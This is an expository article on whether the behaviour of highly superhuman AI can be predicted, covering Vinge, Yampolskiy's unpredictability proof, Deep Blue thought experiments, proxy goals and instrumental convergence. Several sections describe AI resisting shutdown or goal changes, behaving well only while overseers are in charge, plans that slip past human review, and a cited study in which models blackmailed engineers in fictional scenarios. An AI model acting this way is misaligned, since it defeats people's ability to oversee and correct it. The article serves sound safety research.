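# Predicting the behaviour of highly superhuman AI, and when formal guarantees are needed

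## Background: the problem of predicting a more capable system

People usually predict what a dangerous machine will do before they run it. An engineer calculates the load that a crane will bear, or tests a braking system over thousands of stops, and trusts the result because cranes and brakes do not search for new ways of behaving. Artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to predict because an AI system can search for ways to reach a goal, and a good enough search finds ones its makers never thought of. A *superhuman system* is an AI system that reaches its goals better than any person in some domain, and a *highly superhuman* one does so by a wide margin in nearly all domains. Whoever decides whether to run such a system needs to know how much of its behaviour anyone can predict, by what method, and whether that is enough when a mistake might be permanent.

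AI in late 2026 is superhuman in some domains and not in others. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, listed Go, chess, poker and drone racing among the activities in which machines already outperformed people, and the list has grown since. A modern AI system is mostly a neural network, a mathematical structure of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Programmers write the instructions in an ordinary computer program, but nobody writes a network's weights. Instead, developers *train* the network by repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its score on some task. The finished network does the task, but it contains no text where a reader could look up its goal. Aguirre concludes that such systems are "inherently unpredictable", and compares reading the weights to looking for thoughts by peering into a brain.

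### Four terms

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) imagines an automatic bottle factory that runs at maximum production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before finding out that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. With a few invented details, the factory can illustrate four terms that the rest of the subject depends on.

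A *goal* is the outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about, in this case making as many bottles as possible. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as "if there is sand in the hopper, start another batch". A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "the warehouse never holds more than 50,000 unsold bottles". A *proof about a program* is a chain of logical steps from the program's instructions and some stated assumptions to a conclusion about everything the program can do. If the instructions make the program check the stock before each batch and reject any batch that would take the count past 50,000, it follows that the limit holds whatever orders come in.

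The proof covers every possible sequence of orders, whereas a test covers only the weeks in which somebody watched the factory. But the proof assumes that the stock count is right. If a forklift driver leaves a few pallets uncounted behind the boiler house, the theorem remains true but the owner still has too many bottles. Any proof about consequences therefore depends on a *world model*, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts. The specification is also weak, since an idle factory would satisfy it.

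### From Wiener to Yampolskiy

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a machine can produce things its makers did not put into it, contrary to popular belief. His example was the checkers program. The programmer supplied a list of factors to weigh, such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and the program used its record of past games to adjust the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

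Wiener's main worry, though, was speed. He allowed that people may in principle come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but they may do so long after the machine has finished. Human control works by feedback, so an overseer needs timely information as well as a working off switch. Wiener compared an overseer without this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because the brain receives no signal about the body's position. Where a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, he wanted its makers to be certain beforehand that they had given it the purpose they truly had in mind, and not "a colorful imitation" of it.

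Wiener also explained why experience might not provide that assurance. A machine for "push-button war" can't be trained on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. Its designers would have to use a war game, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing national survival. This problem can arise even when the machine is no cleverer than its makers, and Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

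In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Part of his account of how this would happen came from I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could build its own superior. As evidence for unpredictability, Vinge cited writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out specifically what technology will do and who kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty is decent evidence that it is hard to write a detailed story about minds better than one's own, but much weaker evidence that people can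 know nothing about such minds.

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments from thirteen people, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Bostrom was "not at all sure" that the unpredictability Vinge described would hold. He thought that a superintelligence would start to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that the people who built it could influence its values, which would then determine most of what the world became. In the same exchange, Vinge stated his position more mildly than in his essay, saying that progress after superhuman intelligence would be less understandable than past progress.

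In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what an observer might still know about a more capable agent. He asks the reader to picture a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict each turn but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. That prediction requires believing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get them there, and knows the city. Writers on AI now use the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being less sure of a smarter agent's exact actions while being more sure of the outcome it will bring about.

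A reader objected under the post that there is nothing strange about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anybody can predict the temperature of the room without predicting when the heating will come on. The objection seems right, and it shows how much such predictions depend on knowing the goal. A thermostat's goal is set by a person and shown on the dial, but a trained network has no equivalent setting to read.

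In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offered a proof that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person. If someone could, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be as smart as the system, which is a contradiction. The proof only rules out predicting every decision in every domain. It does not rule out predicting most decisions, or the general kind of decision, and Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. The proof also doesn't apply to small closed games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and no machine can improve on it.

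### The argument in four steps

The case for wanting more than tests before running a highly superhuman system goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can foresee the exact actions of a system much more capable than its overseers.
2. People can foresee the outcomes of those actions only if they know the system's goals.
3. Tests cover too few situations to establish what those goals are.
4. So where nobody could undo an error, people need something stronger than testing before they run the system.

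Every one of these steps is in dispute.

Critics of the first claim mostly accept it but question whether it matters. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on systems so complex that the only way to find out their detailed behaviour is to run them step by step. A description of the same systems that leaves out small-scale detail can still be predictable. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argued that even with much less reliable predictions people could exclude some futures, starting with those that the laws of physics forbid. But excluding futures requires a fairly complete idea of what the system could do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses that term for cases where people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds. How often this will happen outside board games is a matter of judgment.

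The second step depends on the word "only", which is probably too strong. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI research agenda, that an agent can meet nearly any goal better with more resources. If so, people can predict that a superintelligent agent would tend to acquire resources even if they don't know what it would use them for. Knowing the goal may also not be enough, because many routes lead to the same outcome, and Yampolskiy holds that the great majority of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. For example, a driver who cared only about catching the flight might drive on the pavement to reach the airport.

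Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the third step with work that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. A program that searched for circuit designs by simulated evolution was set up to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. If the researchers had simulated the board with only the features that seemed relevant, the search would not have found this solution, and they would have had no warning that it was possible.

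Still, people often infer goals from behaviour and often do it well. The reader who mentioned the thermostat also pointed out that a champion's track record is reason enough to predict another win. Developers can also make tests much harsher than ordinary use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to strengthen testing, including testers who actively hunt for failures and simulations that vary their conditions at random. But it argues that testing alone falls short, because all such evidence assumes that the test situations resemble those in which the system will later act. Predictions from a track record rely on the same assumption.

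People readily accept the fourth step in other fields. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But "something stronger than testing" could mean either a general theory of bridges or a theorem about one bridge. Soares and Fallenstein hold that when the stakes are this high, even extensive testing is insufficient. They also want a "formal understanding", meaning a precise account of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an account of why this particular system should solve it. They call techniques for proving programs correct crucial, but leave them out of their agenda because many others already work on them. Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantitative guarantee, such as a sound upper limit on the probability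 that the system breaks its specification.

One can also accept that guarantees are needed but doubt that anyone can provide them. Yampolskiy thinks that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible, though safer AI remains possible. Aguirre would rather that nobody built autonomous, general, smarter-than-human systems until science and governance have caught up. Vinge expected both rules and bans to fail. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a less able machine, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous machines.

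### Two things called "formal"

Many proposals for something stronger are called "formal", which can mean two things. In proposals for *formal alignment*, the designer replaces an instruction such as "run the factory well" with a mathematical formula for the goal, and builds a system to pursue whatever the formula specifies. A *formal guarantee* is a mathematical proof, under stated assumptions, that a system meets a specification or violates it with at most a given probability.

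A mathematical goal and a proof about a system's behaviour can exist independently. The owner of the bottle factory could write down an exact formula for profit over ten years and train a network to maximise it, but that wouldn't prove anything about what the network will do. It might pursue something else, or raise profits by cheating the customers. It is possible, however, to prove that the factory will keep to the limit of 50,000 bottles even if nobody has written down what the factory is for.

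Writers in the field use "formal alignment" in two senses. *Formal Alignment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, takes alignment to mean a match between an AI and human intent, values or preferences. It uses the term for stating that match precisely enough to verify mathematically whether a proposed mechanism would achieve it, so this sense concerns proofs. Other writers use the term for building a system around a mathematical goal. The difference matters because the two approaches fail for different reasons. A mathematical goal does harm when the formula leaves out something people care about, and a more capable system will probably do more harm. A proof misleads when its assumptions about the world are false, as with the pallets behind the boiler house.

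## Choosing what to predict: actions, outcomes or limits

Predicting a system can mean predicting its exact actions, where those actions will lead, or what it will be unable to do. Some of these predictions may be possible when others are not. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its next move, but they could have predicted that it would play to win and that its bishops would never leave the colour of square they started on.

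### Why nobody could call Deep Blue's moves

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the usual explanation for why people can't foresee the exact moves of a program they wrote that plays better than they do. Anyone who could foresee exactly where Deep Blue would play in every position could make the same moves against Kasparov and do at least as well as Deep Blue did. The entry limits this argument to games too complicated for perfect play and to people who predict without a machine's help.

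A belief about a chess player's strength can help predict who will win, even when the player's moves are unpredictable. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of an amateur trying to guess a grandmaster's next move. The amateur can only pick the move that looks best to an amateur, so the guess would be the same for Kasparov as for "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. The belief that Kasparov is better affects only the forecast of the result, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it.

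Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) describes an imaginary chess opponent that moves at random, with probabilities taken from an observer's forecasts of Kasparov's moves. In a later version, the forecasts are of Deep Blue's moves and the imaginary opponent is called RandomBlue. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game. An observer who has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose can give each a probability of 5%, and RandomBlue then chooses by rolling a 20-sided die. On every later turn, the observer writes down new probabilities for Deep Blue's move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about either machine's next move in any position, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

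The 5% forecasts meet one common standard, which is that they are *calibrated*. Events that calibrated forecasters call 5% likely happen 5% of the time, and exactly one of the 20 moves happens on each turn. But this standard is easy to meet. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Someone who always gives heads and tails 50% each is perfectly calibrated, since half of the things they call 50% likely happen, but they have said nothing useful about the coin.

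An observer can have the same expectations about two players' moves but opposite expectations about the result. Suppose that a game lasts ten turns, and that on each turn only one of 20 possible moves avoids defeat. The observer cannot tell which one it is, and so gives each move a 5% probability whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue is playing. But the observer is confident that Deep Blue will find the saving move on almost every turn. RandomBlue finds it one time in 20, so the probability that it survives all ten turns is $1/20^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. The observer expects different results because Deep Blue's choices depend on which moves are good and RandomBlue's don't, and the observer can know this without knowing which moves are good.

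In real chess, the rules determine which moves are good, so an observer with unlimited time could work them out and would no longer assign every move a 5% probability. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains the same effect with the chess program Stockfish 17. Neither people nor Stockfish can examine every possible game. Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer is surer of the result than of the moves, therefore comes from limited computing power rather than anything mysterious about intelligence.

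Better forecasts would make RandomBlue stronger, but even a small chance of blundering on each turn adds up over a game. Suppose a good player supplies the probabilities and puts only 5% on blunders each turn. RandomBlue would still get through 40 turns without a blunder only about 13% of the time ($0.95^{40}$). The forecaster could cut the 5% to zero only by recognising every blunder. Readers of *Expected Creative Surprises* discussed whether Kasparov would beat a version that used his own probabilities for his moves, but they did not settle the question. One of them noted that a player who had solved chess would put 100% on the right move every time, so the randomised version would be as strong as the player.

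A surprising move also has opposite implications depending on which machine plays it. Say the observer thinks move A would give the machine a 60% chance of winning, move B 55% and move C 20%, and Deep Blue plays C. Deep Blue's program picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, so its search must have rated C above A and B. C is probably much better than it looked, because otherwise the observer must have overrated every alternative. If A really is worth 60%, then C is worth more than 60%, and the observer should be less hopeful of winning. If RandomBlue plays C, the die has landed on a bad move, and the observer can expect to win sooner.

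This reasoning assumes the machine is strong. When a program with no record of winning makes a strange move, the best explanation may well be a bug. Even when a strong player makes a surprising move, that is only evidence that the move serves the player's goal, not that it is good for anyone else.

### What the proof of unpredictability leaves open

Yampolskiy's proof extends the chess argument to all decisions. Anyone who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and so would match its intelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. Yampolskiy applies the result even to people who know the system's final goal, as Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win.

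The proof's weak point is the step from predicting decisions to making them. A reader of the Arbital entry objected to this step, noting that someone with enough paper could carry out every step of Deep Blue's computation by hand and get the move exactly. If a machine examines 100 million positions a second and a person examines one, the person would need more than three years without sleep to reproduce one second of the machine's search. There is no contradiction in predicting the move this way, but the prediction would come too late to use in a game with a clock. The proof therefore has to assume that the person predicts as fast as the machine decides.

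It also has to assume that the person works alone. Somebody with a copy of the system can predict the original's decisions by giving the copy the same inputs, including any random numbers. The person and the copy together are as smart as the original, but this doesn't contradict the definition, which compares the system only with people.

The main problems with using copies are practical. Running a copy means running a superintelligence and exposing anyone who reads its output to whatever it writes. The operator also needs the original's inputs before the original receives them, and can test the copy on many invented situations but not on the exact ones the original will face. The Arbital entry similarly notes that an agent designing a successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive or do.

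For some machines, no feasible amount of extra computing would be enough to predict every step. Michael Nielsen suggested on a mailing list in 1998 that no ordinary computer in our universe, however large, could simulate a modest quantum computer. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, doubted that this kind of incomprehensibility mattered, since people already understood a growing amount about quantum computers without having any. Nielsen (1998), in a reply with the same title, agreed. People can know a lot about what a machine can and can't do even if they can't reproduce its behaviour step by step.

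Statistical prediction also remains possible, as Yampolskiy grants. He suggests measuring a system's unpredictability by *Bayesian surprise*, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. As a rule of thumb, the surprise should be proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue is a counterexample, because it has no intelligence but its moves can be as surprising as Deep Blue's. If the observer thinks 20 moves are equally likely, learning which one was played gives $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information, whichever machine played it. The rule works better for beliefs about which moves are good, because Deep Blue's choices give the observer a reason to revise those beliefs and RandomBlue's do not.

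Partial prediction can also be very useful. Even a weak player can predict many of a grandmaster's moves. For example, if White takes Black's queen and Black can safely take back, Black nearly always will. A high success rate is some comfort to somebody deciding whether to run a powerful system, but the harm may come from the few decisions they failed to predict.

### A version based on world models

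Another version of the argument uses the terms of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The *value* of a situation is the total reward that the system can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Under the best possible policy, values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$v^*(s) = \max_a E\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v^*(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

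Here $s$ is the present situation, $a$ is an action, $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward, and $S_{t+1}$ is the situation that follows. $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and $E$ stands for an expected value. In words, a situation is worth as much as the best action available in it, counting both the immediate reward and the worth of the situation that follows. To estimate the expected value, a system that plans ahead needs a world model, which predicts how its surroundings are likely to respond to each action.

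Deriving the system's next action therefore requires knowing its present state, its world model and the values it assigns. The next premise is that more intelligent systems have better world models, because a system needs a good one to act well in many different situations. Suppose a less intelligent system B tries to predict a system A. B's world model is then less accurate than A's. But to predict A's behaviour, B would have to use its own model to reproduce A's more accurate one, which is a contradiction.

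One objection is that B's model, though less accurate, could make up for this by being faster or simpler. The argument's proponents reply that most environments reward speed and efficiency as well as accuracy. The more intelligent system has probably been more exposed to these pressures, so it should have fewer inefficiencies for B to exploit. They add that artificial neural networks already run much faster than brains. They accept that a less intelligent predictor could in theory have an advantage in speed, but find it implausible in practice.

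The reply holds for a person who must predict the machine unaided and as fast as it acts, but not for one who has a copy of the network, or a large computer and a month to spare. The copy contains the better model, whoever runs it. The reinforcement-learning version of the argument therefore has the same gaps as Yampolskiy's.

It also overstates what a predictor needs. An action shows only which option ranked highest, and very different world models can rank the same option highest. Somebody who knows nothing about meteorology can predict that a meteorologist will take an umbrella when the sky is black. A model that is worse overall can also be better in some areas. B might know less than A about almost everything but more about how A works, particularly if B designed A.

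This version adds a reason to expect gradual change. Yampolskiy's proof applies only once a system is smarter than any person, whereas world models can improve by degrees. If the argument is roughly right, exact prediction should become harder well before any system crosses that threshold. This seems plausible, but the supporting evidence is thin. The proponents point out that people are often surprised by what new AI systems can do. That is mostly a failure to predict what training will produce, which is a different task from predicting what an already trained system will do.

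### Predicting where the actions lead

In their replies to Vinge, Bostrom and Nielsen largely gave up on predicting actions and asked what else people could foresee. Bostrom pointed out that Vinge's claim was very strong. If it were true, people would have no way to learn anything about the world after superhuman intelligence, and so no reason to try to make it turn out well.

Bostrom's alternative, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, was to predict futures from values. Superintelligent agents would be good at reshaping the world to suit whatever they valued, so each possible value defines an "attractor", the arrangement of the world that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. Listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears would give a fairly short list of futures. If several superintelligences competed, economic theory would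 add some predictions about how rational competitors behave.

Like predicting that a driver will reach the airport, predicting an outcome on this scale requires knowing what the agent wants. Bostrom made an exception for builders who accidentally give the machine values they didn't intend, which he treated as a serious mistake. With trained networks the exception could be the normal case, because nobody writes the goal in and reading it out afterwards is hard. Even knowing the machine's values might not tell people much about the outcome. Bostrom noted that it could be hard to compute what a universe with the greatest possible amount of pleasure would physically look like.

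Nielsen objected to treating predictability as all or nothing. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very probable. A useful prediction only has to show that some futures are more likely than others. Nielsen was unsure how well this would work for social, political and economic institutions, which people find hard to forecast even in the world they already know.

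The page on Stockfish argues that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal, but this holds only if the goal is achievable. With only a king against a king and queen, Stockfish cannot win however well it plays, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

### When the details average out

An outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not, either because the steps average out or because somebody chooses them to reach that outcome. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected to its airport example by pointing out that a pinball's path off the bumpers is hard to calculate, yet everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity gets it there without any intelligence. Another reader gave what seems to be the right reply, which is that the probabilities of bouncing left or right at each bumper are enough to work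 out where the ball ends up, whereas predicting the result of Kasparov's game also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

Physicists rely heavily on averaging. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly $10^{25}$ molecules of air in an office. The path of any single molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but a cheap thermometer and some knowledge of the heating are enough to forecast the temperature.

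Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for the same effect in *computationally irreducible* processes, whose detailed future can be found only by running them step by step. They worked with simple cellular automata, each a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

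To *coarse-grain* a rule, the physicists divided the row into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that the blocks would obey. Their condition was strict:

$$C\left(f_A^{\,T \cdot t}\, a(0)\right) = f_B^{\,t}\, C\left(a(0)\right)$$

The starting row is $a(0)$, $f_A$ is the original rule, $f_B$ is the new one, and $C$ is the operation that blurs blocks into cells. Each step of the new rule covers $T$ steps of the original. The equation requires that running the original rule and then blurring gives exactly the same result as blurring first and then running the new rule.

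Israeli and Goldenfeld managed this for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. But if you replace each block of three cells with a 1 when all three are 1, and with a 0 otherwise, the blocks obey rule 128, under which a cell stays at 1 only if both of its neighbours are also 1. Solid stretches of 1s shrink steadily from both ends, so it is easy to work out when each will vanish. The search failed for the other 16 rules, and they did not know whether this was due to limited computing power or to something deeper.

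The finding is less impressive for rule 110, which was, as far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, the only one of the 256 rules that had been proved irreducible. The only predictable rule among the 256 that they could coarse-grain it to was rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 after one step. They did this by marking only the blocks that read 01010, a pattern that rule 110 never produces. The coarse description is correct, but it predicts only that this pattern will not appear. *Prediction* somewhat overstates this result when it describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" when coarse-grained. Rule 146 gives a more substantial prediction, but nobody had proved that it was irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld also constructed an automaton that runs rules 110 and 128 side by side. It is irreducible as a whole, but its rule 128 half is easy to predict. This shows that an irreducible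 system can be partly predictable, although the example seems a little contrived.

In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that the chance of finding at least one coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. They could try every way of coarse-graining small blocks and keep whichever one worked. But an overseer of an AI system already has a specific question, such as whether anybody will get hurt, and cannot replace it with another that happens to be answerable.

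Agents also make averaging less reliable. The temperature of the office is predictable partly because air molecules don't act to change it. If someone in the room likes it cold, the forecast depends on whether they can open the window.

### What a system cannot do

If the person can't reach the window, it stays shut whether or not they like the cold. Predictions about limits are attractive because they hold whatever the agent's goal is. But to make one, an observer must know everything the agent might be able to do.

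This is possible in small closed games such as noughts and crosses. Yampolskiy (2020) accepts in *On Controllability of AI* that people can check a fixed program for this game at the level of its source code, and he calls such a program fully controllable, explainable and safe. The concession is notable because he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

But the game is closed only if the player can do nothing except play. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses machine that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The radio, at least, is not far-fetched, since Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit worked as a radio receiver. Every game runs on a physical computer in a physical room, which is a much more complicated domain than the game.

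Well-understood science provides another kind of limit. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, no amount of intelligence should let an agent turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals, because people have observed the rules of chemistry very precisely and know the molecular behaviour behind them. There is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel to new places, because if it were possible, it would be even harder to explain why nobody from elsewhere seems to have arrived.

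Nielsen added that people can discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982, two groups of researchers used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Computer science also supplies limits. No ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, and modest examples of it would take more time and space than any machine could have. Vinge had suggested that a world with superhuman intelligence could attain any goal people could state and objectively measure. After reading Nielsen's examples, he agreed that some clear goals were unattainable.

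These limits are about as reliable as anything people know, but most of them rule out too little to help an overseer. A machine that can't travel faster than light, copy unknown quantum states or turn other elements into gold by chemistry could still do nearly everything people worry about.

An agent may be cognitively uncontainable in a domain that is rich and only partly understood, meaning that it has winning options people cannot list in advance. Yudkowsky calls the uncontainability strong when people would not recognise a winning option even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a clever solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. An overseer who plans to review a system's proposals and block the dangerous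 ones could therefore let one through, because a strongly uncontainable agent's best plan could look harmless or like a mistake.

Such an agent need not be smarter than people overall. A program that is worse than its makers at most things can still surprise them by searching among options that people have difficulty handling. Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description.

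The strongest candidate for an uncontainable domain is human psychology. It is very complicated, much of it is unknown, and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. Yampolskiy also quotes a more general argument from history. People in the 10th century could not have listed the options open to people in the 20th, although both had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This argument seems weaker for chemistry, where the rules are precise and well tested, than for psychology, where nobody has a list of everything a stranger could say to get a guard to unlock a door.

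Computers fall somewhere in between. A program's instructions are as explicit as the rules of chess, but by Rice's theorem, no single method can decide for all programs whether they will show a given kind of behaviour. A computer in ordinary use also runs programs by many different programmers, who mostly ignored the physical quirks of the hardware, and its users may open malicious attachments. An overseer who wants to rely on a limit must keep such a system closed or show that the list of ways out is complete. Otherwise, the overseer has to predict outcomes, which requires knowing the system's goal.

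## Predicting from the system's goals

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. The developers of a trained network choose what to reward, but the network may learn to pursue something else that happened to correlate with the reward during training.

In a well-known example, a video-game character was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. While the coin stays there, an observer can't tell whether the character is seeking the coin or just running right. If somebody moves the coin, the character runs past it as skilfully as ever. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this case together with a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease.

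Running right is a *proxy goal*, a goal that agrees with the intended one in training but leaves out something that matters. Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer becomes more confident about the outcome as the agent becomes more capable. This is the main strength of outcome prediction, but it becomes a weakness when the observer is wrong about the agent's goal, because the observer then becomes more confident in the wrong outcome.

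### What nearly any goal implies

Soares and Fallenstein's point that more resources help with nearly any goal also applies to staying in operation. A machine that makes bottles won't finish if somebody switches it off halfway, and neither will one that looks for cures. Each also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a machine with a new goal would stop working towards the old one. Bostrom called this pattern *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals converge on the same means, or instruments. The argument assumes only that the machine plans well, so it applies even if the machine doesn't fear death or enjoy power.

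A system will seek extra resources only if they would serve its goal and its planner considers getting them. Stockfish would win more games on a bigger computer, but it never looks for one because its search covers only moves on the board. A system that cares only about the next ten minutes would gain little from acquiring a power station. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* applies similar reasoning to AIs that aim for high reward, or for whatever else makes training favour them. A system that cares only about the reward for its current actions shares no goal with other copies of itself, and many such systems would settle for something people could easily give them. Redwood Research still expects wildly superhuman versions of these AIs to pose an enormous risk that people lose control.

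Instrumental convergence also predicts only that a system will tend to gather resources, not which ones or how. Renting a server would fit the prediction as well as stealing one. A system that expects its overseers to shut it down for stealing has a good reason not to steal yet. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts good behaviour for as long as the overseers are in charge, and they would see the same behaviour from a system with harmless goals.

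Behaviour that looks like self-preservation may have another cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which earlier models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They think that a model whose safety training doesn't cover such a situation treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by acting like an AI from science fiction. In one test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A system planning to protect its goal would have little reason to behave differently under another name. So these experiments are fairly weak evidence for instrumental convergence, though blackmail is harmful whatever its cause.

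### How a nearly right goal can fail

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why a goal that is 90% right can give results that are far less than 90% as good.

Suppose a valley gets 10 units of river water a day. The farms use $a$ units, the household taps use $b$, and people value the result at

$$V = \ln a + \ln b, \qquad a + b \le 10.$$

With logarithms, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as either amount approaches zero. This is about right for drinking water. Suppose a machine manages the river, and its proxy goal is to maximize $a$ because its developers measured only crops.

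| Water for farms ($a$) | Water for taps ($b$) | True value ($V$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the farms and the taps use 2 units each, and the other 6 run into the sea. The machine first sends the spare water to the farms, which doubles the true value. After that, it can increase $a$ only by closing taps. By the time the farms get 9.58 units, the true value has fallen back to where it started. As the farms' share rises from 8 to 9.99 units, the proxy goes up by a quarter and the true value drops by about 5.08. The machine has no reason to choose the best division, 5 units each, which is worth 3.22.

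Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version. In their model, how well off people are depends on $L$ features of the world, the proxy covers only $J < L$ of them, and resources are limited. Under conditions they set out, a machine that keeps optimising a fixed proxy eventually makes people worse off without limit. A weaker machine might never get past the first stage, where more water for the farms makes the valley better off. Anyone who tested only the weaker machine would conclude that crops were a good measure of welfare.

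How bad the ending is depends heavily on the shape of the value function. If people valued the water at $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, the value would start at 2.83, rise to 4.24 and fall to 3.16 when the taps ran dry. The machine would have overshot, but the valley would still be better off than at the start. The disaster happens only if the proxy omits something that people cannot do without and that competes with the proxy for the same resources. Both properties seem common in real life, but nobody knows how common they would be among the things a developer forgets.

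The result also assumes that the proxy stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can do better if they update it, as the valley's residents presumably would when their showers slowed to a trickle. But they can update it only if the machine lets them, and instrumental convergence gives a capable machine a reason to resist. As a system gets stronger, predicting a good outcome therefore requires either more accurate knowledge of its goal or confidence that people will still be able to correct that goal.

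### Whether goals can be known before behaviour

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting an AI's behaviour from its goals is circular, because people have to know the behaviour before they can know the goals. They consider three views of what an AI's goals, or *utility function*, might be.

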